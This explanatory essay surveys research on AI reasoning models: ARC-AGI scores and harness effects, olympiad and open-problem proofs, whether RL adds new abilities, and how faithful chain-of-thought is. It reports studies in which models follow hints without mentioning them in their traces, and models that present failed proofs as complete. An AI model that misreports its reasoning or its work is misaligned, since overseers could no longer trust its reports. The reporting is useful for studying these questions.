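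Part of the tendency to guess comes from learning to predict text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI, proves that this training would produce a model that makes errors even if the training text contained none. The argument is that writing a valid answer is at least as hard as judging whether a given answer is valid, and a model will sometimes judge wrongly. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid all errors, but it would be useless.

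Tests can encourage models to guess. If a correct answer earns a point and a wrong answer loses nothing, a guess can only raise the score. Jackson and colleagues subtract a point for each wrong answer, so a guess with probability q of being right earns 2q − 1 points on average. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong. For a medical or legal question, where a confident mistake can do far more harm than a blank, the model should be much more than 50% sure before it answers.

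## How do reasoning models do on problems unlike any they have seen?

The strongest models do very well. By November 2026 they had solved nearly all the puzzles in two tests designed to be unfamiliar, and that year AI systems proved theorems that nobody had proved. Many weaker models still solve almost none of the puzzles in one of the tests.

These results bear on the common argument that language models only recombine their training data. If this means that every step in a model's answer resembles something the model has seen, the claim is hard to test, and it is also true of most human proofs. A stronger version is that a model can't solve a problem unless its training data contained the solution or something very similar.

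The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the best-known tests of this ability, took a position close to the stronger version in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It argued that non-reasoning models can only retrieve and blend patterns they have learned, and that reasoning models can adapt somewhat but are dependable only in fields where they have broad knowledge and where their answers could be checked exactly during training.

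### Puzzles with a hidden rule

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first ARC test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. Here is a small puzzle in the same style, where a dot is an empty cell, X is gray, R is red, B is blue and Y is yellow:

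```
Example 1               Example 2               Test
input       output      input       output      input
R . . . .   R . . . .   . X . . B   . X . . B   X X . . .
. . X X .   . . R R .   . X . . .   . X . . .   . . . X .
. . X X .   . . R R .   . . . . .   . . . . .   . . X X X
. . . . .   . . . . .   . . . . .   . . . . .   . . . X .
X X . . .   X X . . .   X X X X X   B B B B B   . Y . . .
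```

In Example 1, a gray square turns red. The rule might be that squares turn red, that the upper gray shape changes, or that the gray shape nearest the red cell takes its color. Example 2 rules out all three, because the shape that changes is a line at the bottom, it turns blue, and the other gray shape is nearer to the blue cell. The simplest rule that fits both examples is that the largest gray shape takes the color of the one colored cell. In the test grid, the gray cross should therefore turn yellow and the other two gray cells stay gray.

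Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colors. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but requires several steps of reasoning, and people take about 300 seconds per puzzle, up from 30. At least two people solved each puzzle, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten people tried each one. So all the puzzles are solvable, but a typical person wouldn't solve all of them.

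ARC Prize scores models on puzzles it keeps private, by default without tools. The o3 figure below comes from Chollet and colleagues' 2025 paper on ARC-AGI-2, the Claude Opus 4.5 figure from ARC Prize's review of 2025, and the 2026 figures from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
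| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |

Much cheaper systems improved too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best private score in ARC Prize's annual competition, where entries must run offline on limited hardware, rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry, built on an open model, that scored 87% on the public leaderboard. In it, several agents write and test programs that transform the grids, and another model call then reviews and revises the answers.

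Because the puzzles are private, the models probably didn't remember the answers, but they may have practiced on very similar puzzles. A program can check the answer to a grid puzzle, so a developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. *ARC-AGI-3* says the foundation believes something like this happened, whether or not developers intended it. It cites as evidence a reasoning trace in which Gemini 3 Deep Think translated numbers into ARC's colors, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colors.

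That trace shows that Gemini had seen ARC material, as expected given that many puzzles are public, but it doesn't show how much Gemini had practiced. A result from the 2026 competition suggests that a model can score fairly well through practice with the format. Faisal reports that a network trained from scratch, with only 76 million parameters and therefore little room for general knowledge, scored 35.7% on the public leaderboard.

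### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with games. The model sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. On each turn it can press one of a few keys, undo its last move or click on a cell, depending on the game. No one tells it what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or recognizable objects, and the designers tried to avoid resemblance to existing games. They also considered two games too alike if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs.

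Each game has several levels. The first is easy and teaches the basic controls, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner.

The score rewards models for learning quickly. For each completed level it is

level score = (actions a person needed ÷ actions the model needed)²

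with a cap on how much a model can gain by beating people. The human figure is roughly the median among testers who completed the level. If people need 10 actions and the model needs 20, it gets 25%, and if it needs 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that finished only the first, as efficiently as people did, would score 6.7%.

In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, so the leading models were failing most of the opening levels, which are easy, or finishing them very inefficiently. ARC Prize's frequent claim that people can solve 100% of the games means, here too, that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the public game logs that the average human tester would score 48%.

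The failures that spring fit the recombination argument well. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning traces from the two models, which both scored below 0.5%. The models repeatedly misidentified the new games as Tetris, Frogger, Breakout or other familiar ones, and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply.

The models also noticed facts without using them. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had learned how to turn the container by its fourth step and had seen paint pour by its sixth, but it never combined the two. In another game, it finished the first level in 37 actions with the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into place, and Opus never recovered from that mistake.

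Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly every private game in one of ARC Prize's two test setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in this setup, at its highest reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote notes in a compact notation of its own. For example, in a game about mechanisms that stretch and turn, it recorded their lengths and orientation, then planned which to extend or shorten. ARC Prize had expected that even successful models would need far more exploration than people, and it acknowledges that Astra did not.

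Marcus, who had long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, called Astra impressive and these notes "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He added that nobody knew how robust the ability was.

Twenty-five public games had been available since March, so developers may have trained their models on generated games of the same general kind, as *ARC-AGI-3* warned. Such practice could teach a model to explore carefully and keep good notes, but the model still had to discover the rules and goal of each private game.

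Not every model that does well on ARC-AGI-2 also does well on ARC-AGI-3. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.8% on the same tests. A high score on new puzzles of a familiar kind therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a model will play an unfamiliar game.

### Why one model scored both 70% and 100%

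In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's standard setup and 100% in the Provider Adapter setup. The setups differ in what information the model can retain.

OpenAI investigated this in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

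OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarizes a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one-sixth as many tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize also found a large difference when it later tested Astra on the private games.

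| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7% in the standard setup at maximum effort. With effort at "none", the model should have little private reasoning to keep, so much of the gain probably came from better access to the game's history.

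Neither setting gives a model any hints about the games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that are open to all of a provider's customers, but not software designed for the benchmark. ARC Prize now reports both scores. It keeps the standard setup because it gives every model the same conditions, and because it thinks a truly general AI should manage with its own notes.

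The adapted setup is the fairer test of whether models can solve new problems, because a person playing an unfamiliar game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. The standard score instead measures how well a model chooses what to write down when it will forget the rest, which is also useful to know.

Scores achieved with custom software, called a harness, are harder to interpret because its designers may supply part of the solution. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after seeing three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one other game, but the score on another stayed at 0%. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan with it. Their 99% covers only the public games, and they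 reran low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better score. Still, the models' very low scores in the standard setup greatly understated what they could do with help.

### From final answers to full proofs

Competitions such as AIME check only a final number, so a model can earn full credit for a lucky guess or a faulty argument. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov and colleagues tested 11 reasoning models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires written proofs. They ran the first tests soon after the contest, before its solutions could enter the models' training data. Human experts marked each of the six proofs out of 7, as contest judges do.

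The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned about a quarter of the points, and most earned less than 5%. The models skipped steps, made unjustified assumptions, and regularly presented failed proofs as complete. At the time, this was strong evidence that high scores on final answers overstated what reasoning models could do.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved five of the six new problems, and the contest's own graders gave it 35 of 42 points. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model, based on grading by former medalists. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites both announcements.

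Those were stronger models than the ones Petrov and colleagues had tested, and Google's explored several lines of reasoning in parallel. But Yichen Huang and Lin Yang also got correct proofs of five of the six problems from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had done poorly on the American contest. They had the model repeatedly check its proofs for errors and revise them. So part of the earlier failure came from relying on the model's first attempt.

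### Theorems that nobody had proved

An open problem has no known solution for a model to remember, unlike an olympiad problem, which is new to the contestants but already solved by the people who set it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved an open problem in graph theory, the cycle double cover conjecture. A graph is a set of points joined by lines. The conjecture says that if removing any single line never disconnects part of the graph, then some collection of closed loops covers every line exactly twice. The same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so that score doesn't mean that Sol can't solve new problems.

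Anthropic reports that an unreleased version of Claude found a new lower bound in August 2026 related to the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. By its account, Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and Sumner told it to try again. Claude then spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts and checked their ideas numerically against known zeros. The work took 31 million output tokens and did not prove the hypothesis.

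Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* called this AI's first major advance on the subject, but said the hypothesis was no closer to a proof. In November, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it. Alpöge is a mathematician, whereas Sumner had left every mathematical choice to Claude.

In October, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of two results in theoretical computer science that came with machine-checked proofs. The hypothesis said that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the form of Boolean satisfiability in which each statement involves at most three variables, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. According to Anthropic's account, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a Claude model found the core method without human input. Many researchers had assumed the hypothesis was true and built other results on it,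 so the training data would have steered a model toward the wrong answer.

In November, AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson reports both proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). They concern the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers by formulas that differ only in some plus and minus signs. The proofs establish that there is no efficient way to compute the permanent using additions and multiplications, although there are efficient ways to compute the determinant with them.

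These results refute the strong version of the recombination argument, because no training data contained the solutions. They don't refute the weaker version, because each proof uses methods and definitions that people developed, and one can always describe a new proof as a rearrangement of old steps. But that description also fits the work of human mathematicians, so it doesn't identify a limit specific to AI.

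No one has yet settled the narrower claim that models can solve a problem once someone has stated it precisely but can't come up with fundamentally new ideas. Faisal reports that ARC Prize is building its next test, ARC-AGI-4, around this "invention gap".

### What success costs and who checks it

Models can need far more computing than their final answers suggest. GPT-6 Astra's run at maximum effort in the adapted setup cost $17,332 for 55 private games, or about $315 a game, though it learned the games in fewer moves than people did. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it.

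The results also provide little evidence about reliability. ARC Prize runs each model only once. A theorem needs only one successful proof, so Claude's 650 failed ideas used time and tokens but did no other harm. Published proofs also don't show how many other open problems the same models tried and failed to solve.

In nearly all these cases, the system gets feedback on whether it is right. A game shows when the player has completed a level, the examples in a grid puzzle can expose a wrong rule, and a proof checker rejects an invalid step. Marcus expects Astra to do best in such fields and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

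The 2025 olympiad results are the best evidence that models can also solve unfamiliar problems without an outside check. The models wrote their proofs without a program to verify them, and human graders judged the proofs only afterwards. But a contest problem is precisely stated, certain to have a solution, and short enough for a student to solve in a few hours.

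## What does reasoning training add, and does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Reinforcement learning makes models much more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes. Researchers still disagree about whether it also lets models solve problems they could not solve before. The written reasoning often helps produce the answer, but it can leave out things that influenced the answer and include steps that had little effect.

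### Do reasoning models solve anything new?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared reasoning models with their base models, the same networks before reinforcement learning. They gave both up to hundreds of attempts at each question and measured pass@k, the share of questions answered correctly at least once in k attempts. On math, coding and visual problems, the reasoning models led on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. If training had taught the reasoning models to solve new problems, they should have kept their lead however many attempts both got.

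To see how the curves can cross, suppose a test has ten questions. On each attempt, the base model has a 20% chance of solving any of the first eight and a 2% chance of solving either of the last two. Training raises the first figure to 60% but lowers the second to zero.

| Attempts (k) | Base model, pass@k | Reasoning model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 48% |
| 10 | 75% | 80% |
| 100 | 97% | 80% |

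The reasoning model scores three times as high as the base model on one attempt, but the base model scores higher with 13 or more attempts. Real curves look similar. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 from 64.5% to 77.5% with one attempt, but lowered it from 96.2% to 93.0% with 256 attempts. The curves crossed between four and eight attempts.

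Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more often but lose some of them. The base model could also solve nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that a trained model solved. It also assigned a high probability to the trained model's responses, which suggests it could have generated them itself, though this check covered only two problems. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's reasoning traces, apparently taught a model something its base model lacked, since the distilled model beat the base model at every number of attempts.

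### Were the base models guessing?

With enough attempts, a model can get a math answer right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had written valid reasoning at least once for 24 of 25 school math questions it rarely got right, and for five of the six AIME 2024 problems where the readers could judge the reasoning. These samples are small, but the curves also crossed on coding problems, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass the whole set of tests.

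Wen, Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on math in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). They counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the working were correct, and used another language model to judge the working. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. However, the working also had to be complete, so a base model got no credit for a valid solution that skipped steps. The judge had only 8 billion parameters, although the researchers checked its reliability by hand.

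Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only final answers can improve the working. Let p be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, β the chance that faulty reasoning does, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group of attempts, the average advantages, which determine how training changes the model, are

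correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) ÷ σ

faulty reasoning: −p(α − β) ÷ σ

If p is 30%, α is 90% and β is 20%, correct reasoning gets an average advantage of about +1.0 and faulty reasoning about −0.4. Training therefore favors correct reasoning even though no one grades the reasoning itself. This holds only on average, since a faulty attempt that reaches the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one. The argument shows that correct reasoning should become more common, which Yue and colleagues accept, but it doesn't show that any of that reasoning is new, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

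### Gains hidden by losses

Chen and colleagues instead reply that a model's score with 256 attempts can fall even if it has learned to solve some new problems, as long as it has lost the ability to solve more old ones. They tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model began to solve some of these early in training, but as training went on, it stopped solving a larger number of problems that it had solved before.

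They blame the usual training method, which keeps training the model on problems it can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256. More training on such problems can raise its score on one attempt but can't noticeably raise its score on 256, and the model comes to rely on a few solutions. On two hard math tests, continuing from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems raised the average score on one attempt from 37.3% to only 37.7%, while the score on 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

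When the researchers trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its score on 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Training had no correct attempts to reinforce, so it could only make the wrong ones less likely. A refined version of the method raised the score on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more questions out of 30. It changed the score on each of the other three tests by at most 0.4 points.

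This is good evidence that the losses come from a particular way of training, not from reinforcement learning itself, but weaker evidence that the model gained new abilities. If the base model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some of the "unsolvable" problems may only have been very hard for it.

A language model gives almost any text some probability, so a base model could write almost any solution given unlimited attempts. This means there is no clear boundary between a new solution and a very rare one. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore look at practical numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. The useful question is which problems training lets a model solve in a reasonable number of attempts.

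### Longer training and new combinations

Some researchers think the early experiments stopped too soon. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a 2025 project called ProRL argued that prolonged reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. Longer training can require intervention, though. In one extended run in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the model's score on a coding test dropped sharply. The researchers had to reset the training program's internal state and the reference copy that keeps the model from drifting too far before the model could improve further.

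*MATH-Beyond* (2025) points out that many open base models solve nearly all of MATH-500 and AIME 2024 within 1,024 attempts, which leaves little room for a trained model to solve problems its base model couldn't. It offers a harder set, including 41 problems that none of the tested base models solved within 1,024 attempts.

Other studies ask whether a model can combine skills it already has, and their results conflict:

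- In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two math skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy.
- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had practiced on, and found expressions with unfamiliar structures.
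- In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen worked examples of two-part problems learned through reinforcement learning to solve ones with three to five parts. A model that knew the individual skills but had seen no combined examples did not improve.

These findings are compatible if reinforcement learning works only when the model already succeeds some of the time. A model that never succeeds gets no rewards, whereas one that occasionally combines two steps can learn to do so reliably and then add a third. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the dispute unresolved but suggests a similar compromise, in which training may add new behavior near the limit of what the base model can do.

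Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, looked at where in a solution the variety disappears. In Countdown, a program can list every valid solution. For example, the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 can reach a target of 24 as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or as 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. During one training run, a small model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 5% to 28.5%, while the share of valid solutions it found in 320 attempts fell from 34% to 11%.

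Most of the loss came at the first step. For types of solution that the trained model rarely started, supplying an opening such as "4 ×" raised its success rate from 1.8% to 21.2%. An earlier version of the model, given the same kind of opening, succeeded 11.3% of the time. Training had therefore made the model better at finishing these solutions but much less likely to begin them. Blending some of the model's later layers with those of the earlier version reversed part of the loss, increasing the variety of solutions by 37% without lowering the model's score on one attempt.

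Even if reinforcement learning only makes existing steps more reliable, it can greatly improve results on long problems. If errors are independent, raising accuracy per step from 50% to 95% raises the chance of completing a 20-step solution from about one in a million to 36%, which is in effect a new ability for anyone who can run the model only a limited number of times.

Nearly all this research used models with at most 32 billion parameters, because training larger ones is expensive. The leading companies train much larger models for longer and publish few details. The theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 don't settle what reasoning training adds either, since no one appears to have reported how the base models behind those systems perform with the same number of attempts.

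### Reasoning learned from an alphabet game

The second dispute is about the written reasoning itself. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that it imitates patterns in the training data and fails when a problem departs from them. They trained small models from scratch on strings of letters so that they could control exactly what the models had seen.

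The models learned two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string and then the answer. Models got 100% of problems right on pairs of operations they had been trained on. A model trained on three of the four possible pairs got 0.01% right on the fourth. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters.

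In these failures on the fourth pair, the working was always correct but the answer almost never was. The opposite happened when a model that had practiced only "change the letters, then move the first one" was asked to do the operations in reverse order. Its answers were always right, but its working never was. Both orders turn APPLE into CCYRN, so the model could follow the order it had practiced and still reach the correct answer.

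The first kind of mismatch is good evidence that a model can write correct working and still give an answer that doesn't follow from it. The second is less damaging, because the working was a valid route to the answer even though it wasn't what the instructions required.

Zhao and colleagues support their account with a theorem that limits how much worse a model can do on new data:

expected error on the test ≤ average error in training + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more training data

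Here B is the largest possible error and Δ, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much the test differs from the training data. This is only an upper limit on the error, so it allows a model to fail on unfamiliar problems but doesn't predict that it will. Once Δ reaches 0.5, the limit is at least B, which no model's error can exceed anyway.

It is unclear how far the results transfer to large models. The models in the experiment had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters and were trained from scratch on this game alone. With only three pairs of operations to learn, a model could memorize three procedures, and little in its training favored learning the operations separately. A large language model is trained on a vast number of procedures, many of which share steps. The small models also learned by imitating examples, not through reinforcement learning. Goedecke doubts that such a toy example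 supports broad conclusions about reasoning models, partly because reasoning probably depends on language.

Zhao and colleagues found similar trends when they trained two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the game. That makes the result more relevant, but narrow training may itself make a model less flexible. Adding a tiny share of examples of the missing pair, about 0.015%, let models learn it quickly, which suggests the limit is not fundamental.

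Zhao and colleagues also gave an ordinary-language example in which a model contradicted itself about whether the United States was founded in a leap year. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* reports that GPT-5 with reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the question correctly. Large models have also solved private puzzles and planning problems with randomly chosen names, so Zhao and colleagues' results don't describe large models well.

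### What happens when someone corrupts the working?

Changing a trace partway through can show whether it affects the answer. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested this on nine open-weight reasoning models in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. They took problems that all the models had solved, cut each model's own trace at one of five points, and altered it. They added a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia or the start of an unrelated line of reasoning. The model then continued from each altered trace eight times.

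The models recovered in most cases. After a passage about slavery and the Civil War, one model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and returned to it. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. Earlier changes did more harm than later ones. Recovery could make the reasoning much longer, and the Wikipedia text lengthened traces by 53% to 665%, depending on the model.

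The most consistent drop in accuracy came from a change meant to be harmless. The researchers had another model paraphrase the trace so far, which removed many expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check". The reasoning models then continued in the paraphrase's confident style, and several wrote about 60% less. In a separate test on logic problems, adding "Wait" after an unrelated passage early in the trace raised the recovery rate by about 20 percentage points.

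These results show that the trace affects the answer, though partly through its style. The models often wrote out a correction when they recovered, so recovery doesn't mean they were ignoring their working. But the models could already solve all the problems, and most changes left the earlier steps intact for them to reread. Recovery may be much harder on a problem near the limit of a model's ability.

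In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested 13 models on a related task. Each model received a school math question and the beginning of a solution, and had to finish the solution. In one condition, the beginning contained a wrong calculation. The table shows accuracy on 100 problems for five of the models.

| Model | Correct beginning | Wrong calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
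| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

The largest models lost at most eight points. In one question, the supplied solution gave 42 + 14 as 54 instead of 56, and GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27. On another question, Gemini 3 Flash called a wrong figure a typo and recalculated it.

GPT-4o mini's mistake is clear evidence that written working can determine an answer, because changing a number in the working changed the result. But the researchers supplied this working rather than taking it from the model's own trace, and a model asked to complete a solution may treat the beginning as correct.

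However, a 2025 study of open reasoning models, described in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, found that 30% to 60% of the steps in a trace had very little effect on answers to math questions. Cutting out half the steps barely hurt performance. In other experiments the article describes, researchers replaced correct traces with irrelevant ones, or readable working with rows of dots, and the models still did well.

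Some of the removable steps may be repetition, like the correct solution that Claude wrote seven times in one of Apple's published traces. The results with dots suggest that extra tokens can help by giving the network more computation, whatever their content. Neither finding shows that the words are useless in general. Models seem to need the extra text for long calculations, like the running sums in Sinha and colleagues' test, but may be able to answer easier questions without it.

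### Do traces reveal what influenced the answer?

A trace can help produce an answer and still be a poor explanation of it. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. To test faithfulness, they can add a hint to a multiple-choice question. If a model changes its answer to match the hint, the hint influenced it, and a faithful trace should mention that.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models hints that pointed to wrong answers. The models often followed the hints but frequently left them out of their written reasoning. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, also found unfaithful reasoning on realistic questions with no planted hints.

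The hint tests show that traces can be incomplete, not that they have no effect. The tests also use multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer by taking an answer from the prompt without working anything out. A model can't copy the result of a long calculation unless someone has supplied it.

Training does little to make models report every influence on their answers, since methods like DeepSeek's don't grade the written reasoning. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that reinforcement learning probably doesn't encourage faithful traces. Unfaithful traces matter little for a computer-checked proof, which is valid however the model found it, but they matter much more to someone who reads a trace to learn why a model recommended a medical treatment.

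### Is "reasoning" the right word?

Subbarao Kambhampati, whose team also tested language models on planning, thinks the usual vocabulary misleads researchers. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) argues that calling a model's intermediate tokens "thoughts" is not a harmless metaphor, because it implies that they resemble the steps a person would take.

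Kambhampati suggested to Quanta Magazine that models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, which he calls "approximate retrieval". On this view, the trace works like mumbling to jog one's memory. It makes a useful continuation more likely, and its literal meaning may not matter. This would explain why irrelevant traces sometimes work. The view is less convincing for long sums, where a wrong intermediate total changes the answer.

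Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI holds nearly the opposite view, that OpenAI's model reasons as a person would. He told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results came from a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem. He offered no test results for this in the article, but later models have done better on similar puzzles, so it's plausible that at least part of the weakness is gone.

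Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute takes a position between them. She accepts that the written reasoning improves results, but says it may not reflect what happens inside the model and that much of it is unnecessary. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google cares more about whether a system can apply an algorithm reliably than about whether people call this reasoning.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. If reasoning means reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow from one another, then a model that writes a valid new proof has reasoned. If it means that the written steps must be the process that produced the conclusion, the proof alone isn't enough evidence. Researchers would have to examine the trace and the network behind it, which outsiders usually can't do for the leading models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw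 traces. When Bubeck said that anyone could read the chain of thought behind one of OpenAI's mathematical proofs, he was referring to a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

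## Do good test scores carry over to real work?

Models that score higher on tests usually do better at real work too, but the scores overstate how much of that work an employer or client would accept without corrections. Two models with almost the same scores can also differ greatly in how well they do a particular job.

### Epoch AI's own tasks

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tests models on work its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Staff grade the results by hand against the requirements they would set for a colleague. A model's score is the share of those requirements it meets, and Epoch would hand a task over to a model only if it scored 100%.

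Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met this standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable's score of 174 on that index was a record.

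Another employer might find a different gap between test scores and real work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. Astra ranked first overall but did badly at software engineering.

In Epoch's earlier round of results, published in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% each (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). If Epoch kept the same tasks and standards, Anthropic's next model gained 17 points in a few weeks, while OpenAI's did not improve.

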